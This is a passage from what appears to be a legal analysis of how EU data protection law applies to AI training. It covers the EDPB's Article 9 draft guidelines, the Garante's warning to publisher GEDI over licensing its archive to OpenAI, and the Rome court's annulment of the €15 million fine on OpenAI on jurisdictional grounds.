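The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 give developers some leeway on Article 9, based on the Court of Justice's judgment in *GC and Others* (2019). In that case, four people in France wanted Google to stop listing certain links about them, including press reports of criminal proceedings. Taken literally, Article 9 would have made it unlawful to run a search engine, since no operator can check every page for sensitive data in advance. The court held that Article 9's prohibition applies to search engines, but only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, Google has to assess a link when the person concerned asks it to.

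The EDPB thinks this reasoning can extend to web scraping for AI training, in paragraphs 67 to 77 of the draft. It does not deal with licences. Paragraph 5 limits the guidelines to data scraped from external sources and leaves out an organisation's own data, while adding that data protection law still applies there. So the four conditions apply to GEDI's archive only by analogy, and an unfiltered licence would do badly:

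- The processing must resemble a search engine's in relevant ways. Retrieval clearly does. Training does so less obviously, although the EDPB evidently believes that some training can qualify.
- The special categories must be incidental and residual, meaning that the controller does not intend to process them and some get through despite measures to keep them out. OpenAI presumably wanted good Italian prose and had no interest in Rinaldi's chemotherapy. But GEDI's own impact assessment showed that sensitive data would be included.
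- It must be difficult or impossible to tell whether such data is present, and how much. GEDI already knew that it was. Finding all of it would take work, but GEDI can search its archive before handing it over, whereas a bot has to fetch a page before anyone can check it.
- The controller must take measures to prevent the data from spreading. These include filters before collection, deletion as soon as the controller finds such data, output filters, and constant monitoring of what the system produces.

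A licence for a carefully filtered archive would have a better chance. The fourth condition would still be awkward for retrieval, because a search feature is meant to show what the articles say. Google may list the report on Rinaldi until he complains, but an AI developer that followed the EDPB's draft would have to try to suppress mentions of his illness from the start. His trial is a separate problem, because the EDPB wrote its conditions for special categories of data and does not say how they would work for criminal data under Article 10.

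Oddly, this may leave a company that scrapes the open web in a better position than one that signs a contract and assesses the risks first. There is some logic in this, because a publisher that knows what is in its archive can do more to remove it, but it also gives companies a reason not to examine the risks too closely.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a more direct solution as part of its Digital Omnibus package: an exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI. Controllers would have to try to avoid collecting special categories of data and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to keep the data out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. Another proposed article would confirm that AI development can rely on legitimate interest, with an unconditional right to object. The EDPB's July 2026 draft does not use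 such an exception and still treats Article 9 as a prohibition. GEDI would still have trouble under the Commission's text, because it knew about the sensitive data and would have to remove it or show that removal took disproportionate effort. The exception would not cover Rinaldi's trial either.

### After the warning

GEDI and OpenAI were not immediately available when Reuters asked for comment on 29 November 2024, and GEDI does not seem to have replied publicly since. That day, Hersey described the investigation as ongoing. In May 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim ruling in GPDP investigation into agreements between GEDI Gruppo Editoriale* still listed the case as under investigation and recorded no step after the warning.

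GEDI and OpenAI have not published the contract, the price or the impact assessment, or said which years of the archive the agreement covers. It is also not publicly known whether OpenAI ever received archived articles or trained on them, or whether GEDI changed its plans after the warning. The Garante may not have seen the contract either, since it refers in its annual report to an agreement concluded "according to press reports".

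GEDI has been up for sale. At the time of the warning it belonged to Exor, the Agnelli family's holding company. In February 2026 the trade unions SLC CGIL, FISTEL CISL and UILCOM UIL complained in *GEDI CHIARISCA LA SITUAZIONE SULLA VENDITA ALTRIMENTI SI APRE PERCORSO SINDACALE* (2026) of poor communication about the sale. The company had told them that the whole group would be sold, to several buyers. If the newspapers end up with different owners, each owner will have to decide what to do with its part of the archive.

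## Which authority can act against GEDI and which against OpenAI

The Garante warned GEDI but not OpenAI, although both companies would have processed the archive. One likely reason is the EU rules that divide work between national authorities. A Rome court applied those rules against the Garante in March 2026.

### From advice to fines

The GDPR gives every national authority the same powers. These are the ones that matter here, from weakest to strongest:

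- Raising public awareness, under Article 57(1)(b). The Garante used this for the guidance.
- A warning that planned processing is likely to breach the GDPR, under Article 58(2)(a). This is what GEDI received.
- An order to bring processing into line with the law, under Article 58(2)(d), if necessary in a particular way and by a deadline.
- A temporary or permanent limit on processing, including a ban, under Article 58(2)(f).
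- A fine, under Articles 58(2)(i) and 83. For the more serious breaches the ceiling is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A warning doesn't forbid anything, so GEDI could have sent OpenAI the archive afterwards without disobeying the Garante. Article 83(5)(e) lets an authority fine a company for ignoring an order or a ban, but does not mention warnings. To fine GEDI, the Garante would have had to open a case about the transfer itself and show that it breached, for instance, Article 9.

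The warning would have made that case easier to win. An authority can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent breach. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that a breach meets this test if the controller could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not it knew it was breaking the GDPR. After the Garante's written warning, GEDI could hardly claim to be unaware of the problem with data such as Marco Rinaldi's chemotherapy, though it could still argue that the Garante had the law wrong. The Garante could also have stopped a transfer quickly, because its president can sign an urgent ban alone, as he did with ChatGPT.

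### The ChatGPT ban and decision no. 755

On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. Ten days later the Garante's president temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban on condition that OpenAI took nine measures, including a public notice about training, a way for anyone in Italy to object to it, age checks, and an information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI made several of the changes within weeks. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the ban with improving a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

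The Garante kept investigating and on 26 January 2024 notified OpenAI of the alleged breaches. On 15 February the Irish data protection authority formally recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary, founded the previous March, as its establishment in the EU. On 2 November the Garante nevertheless issued decision no. 755, the *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.58% of its 2023 turnover, and ordered a new six-month information campaign.

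OpenAI had told the Garante that more than 99% of the data for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, came from public sources such as Common Crawl, and that the rest was licensed or produced in-house. So scraping mattered far more than licensing for the models of that time, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI said that it left out websites that mainly compile personal information, but that it could not exclude all personal data because the models needed it to learn how language works and to answer questions.

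Two of the Garante's findings concern training. First, OpenAI could not show it had chosen a legal basis before launching ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its first draft assessment of legitimate interest dated from 24 February 2023. Second, OpenAI had not told people how it used their data. Its privacy policy was only in English and did not explain that OpenAI trained models on data about people who had never used ChatGPT, potentially the whole Italian population. OpenAI replied that it had described its use of public web data in research papers and blog posts since 2019. The Garante answered, reasonably, that ordinary people had no reason to look there.

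These findings are narrow. The Garante did not decide whether legitimate interest can justify training on scraped data, and referred that question to the Irish authority. A developer could have avoided both findings by documenting its legal basis in time and publishing a clear notice, even if it had collected the same pages.

More than a third of OpenAI's fine, €5.68 million, was for running the 2023 information campaign without agreeing its content with the Garante. OpenAI ran the campaign mostly through an interview in *la Repubblica* and advertisements there and in *La Stampa*, both GEDI newspapers. The Garante could fine OpenAI for this because it had ordered the campaign.

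### Completed and continuing breaches

Under the one-stop shop in Article 56 of the GDPR, a company whose main or only EU establishment is in one country deals mainly with that country's data protection authority on cross-border processing. This lead authority prepares the decision and consults the other authorities concerned. A company with no EU establishment can face every national authority separately. OpenAI had no EU establishment when the Garante opened its case, but it set one up before the case ended.

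The GDPR does not expressly say what should then happen to the case. EDPB Opinion 8/2019, adopted in July 2019 at the request of the French and Swedish authorities, says that if a company creates a main or single establishment in the EU during a case, the authority handling the case must transfer it to the new lead authority.

The Garante read the opinion as covering only ongoing breaches. It kept jurisdiction over breaches it considered completed before 15 February 2024 and referred the others to the Irish authority.

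| Issue | The Garante's classification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting the March 2023 data leak to the Garante | Completed on 23 March 2023 | €320,000 fine |
| No proof of a legal basis for training before launch | Completed on 30 November 2022 | Part of a €9 million fine |
| Inadequate information about training and other uses | Completed on 30 November 2022 | Part of the same €9 million |
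| No age checks | Completed on 30 November 2022 | Part of the same €9 million |
| Not running the information campaign as ordered | Completed on 15 May 2023 | €5.68 million fine |
| False statements about people in ChatGPT's answers | Continuing | Sent to Ireland |
| Whether legitimate interest could justify the training | Continuing | Sent to Ireland |

Some of these labels look doubtful. A missing privacy notice seems to be a breach that lasts until the company publishes one. When the Garante set the fine, it gave the duration of the €9 million group as 30 November 2022 to 30 March 2023, which is hard to reconcile with breaches completed on the first day. But the Garante's main argument doesn't depend on the exact date, because the four months of missing information in 2022 and 2023 ended well before OpenAI's Irish establishment gained recognition.

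### Why the Rome court annulled the decision

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma, the city's court of first instance, annulled the whole decision, including the new information campaign. The court accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened the case in January 2024, but held that the Garante should have transferred it to Ireland as soon as the Irish authority recognised the Dublin establishment.

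Much of the court's reasoning depends on the word "mainly" in paragraph 16 of Opinion 8/2019, where the EDPB says that the questions it is answering "mainly" concern continuing breaches. The court pointed out that "mainly" does not mean "only". A company is simply more likely to change its establishment during a long breach than a short one. The EDPB treats the final decision as the moment that fixes which authority is competent, and the Garante had not taken one by February 2024.

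The court also thought the Garante's distinction would be unworkable. An authority must know whether it is competent before it examines the merits, but deciding whether a breach is completed or continuing is part of the merits. The distinction would also split one case between several authorities, as had happened here. The Garante argued that the law in force at the time of the breaches should apply. The court answered that only the facts had changed, not the law. It added that other national authorities had sent their own files on OpenAI to Ireland.

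In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga object that the court took the case away from the Garante without showing that Ireland could take it over. The Irish authority's competence comes from the Dublin establishment, and the conduct at issue ended before the authority recognised that establishment. If Ireland has no power over that conduct, they argue, nobody does, and a company could escape responsibility for its launch by opening an EU office before the first fine.

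This is a serious objection, and the GDPR's definition of cross-border processing supports it. Article 4(23), which the court quotes, refers to processing "in the context of the activities" of an establishment in the Union. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT. The court's reading of Opinion 8/2019 seems the more natural, but the opinion is not binding and cannot give the Irish authority a power it lacks under the GDPR. Christakis and Monga suggest that the Court of Justice may have to settle the matter.

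OpenAI raised ten grounds of challenge, and the court upheld the first without ruling on the rest. It therefore did not decide whether the training was lawful or whether OpenAI had chosen its legal basis too late. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), a law firm's commentary, presumes that the Irish authority will now deal with the alleged breaches.

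There is little sign so far of further action against OpenAI over ChatGPT's launch. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, no other European authority had published a final decision on the launch by March 2026, and the Garante was waiting for the court's reasons for annulling its fine before considering an appeal. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reports that the reasons became available on 28 May. No appeal seems to have become public since, and the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ends with the annulment.

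### What this means for GEDI and OpenAI

The court did not discuss the warning to GEDI, but its ruling probably leaves the Garante's power over GEDI intact. GEDI is an Italian publisher and would itself decide whether to hand over its archive. The court cited a 2023 order of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, which upheld the Garante's power to penalise an Italian company that makes decisions about personal data with full and direct autonomy. Even if GEDI's processing counts as cross-border because it has readers or journalists elsewhere in the EU, the Garante would be the lead authority under the one-stop shop, assuming GEDI's main establishment is in Italy.

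The Irish authority is mainly responsible for overseeing OpenAI's own use of the archive. GEDI planned to send the data to OpenAI's Irish company, which since February 2024 has also provided ChatGPT to users in most of Europe. If Marco Rinaldi complained to the Garante about both companies, the Garante could itself investigate GEDI but would normally have to refer the part about OpenAI to the Irish authority. The Garante could still influence the decision on OpenAI, because a lead authority must show its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, and the EDPB settles disputes they cannot resolve.

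In August 2024 the Irish authority went to the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. But that case concerned a social network's use of its own users' posts, so it gives little indication of how the authority would treat a licensed archive or pages scraped from other people's websites.

There are exceptions that let the Garante act without waiting for Ireland:

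- In an urgent case, Article 66 allows it to impose provisional measures in Italy for up to three months. It could perhaps use this if OpenAI were about to train on court reports, since removing the data afterwards is so difficult.
- Under Article 56(2), it can handle a case that concerns only an establishment in Italy or substantially affects only people in Italy. It could argue that an Italian newspaper archive is mostly about Italians, but the archive also names foreigners. The Irish authority would have the first chance to take the case anyway.
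- It can act if the lead authority decides not to.

The Rome court found that none of these applied to decision no. 755.

The one-stop shop doesn't apply to companies without an EU establishment. According to its report on 2025, the Garante restricted the processing of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek early that year. In July 2026, after the Rome judgment, the Garante fined Character Technologies, the American company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, €158,000. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* lists among the company's failings its late appointment of an EU representative, which the GDPR requires only of companies with no EU establishment.

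In November 2026 the Garante imposed a much larger fine, €805 million, on Meta's Irish company, according to Zazoom's *Garante Privacy sanziona Meta per 805 milioni di euro* (2026). The case concerned a Facebook feature that used photos and videos from Android users' phones without specific consent, as imgpress' *Facebook* (2026) reports. The Garante may have been able to act even though the company is Irish because access to information stored on a person's device falls under separate EU privacy rules, to which the one-stop shop does not apply. If so, the fine would not help the Garante against a developer that trains on public web pages, because copying a page from a server doesn't involve accessing information on anyone's device.

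The Garante can therefore act most easily against websites and publishers. It supervises Italian companies that decide for themselves what to publish or license, and Article 55(2) of the GDPR exempts public bodies that process data under a legal duty from the one-stop shop. If the town council left Anna Bianchi's ranking online for longer than the law allows, the Garante could order it to take the page down. A complaint about the copy in OpenAI's training data would normally go to Ireland's data protection authority.
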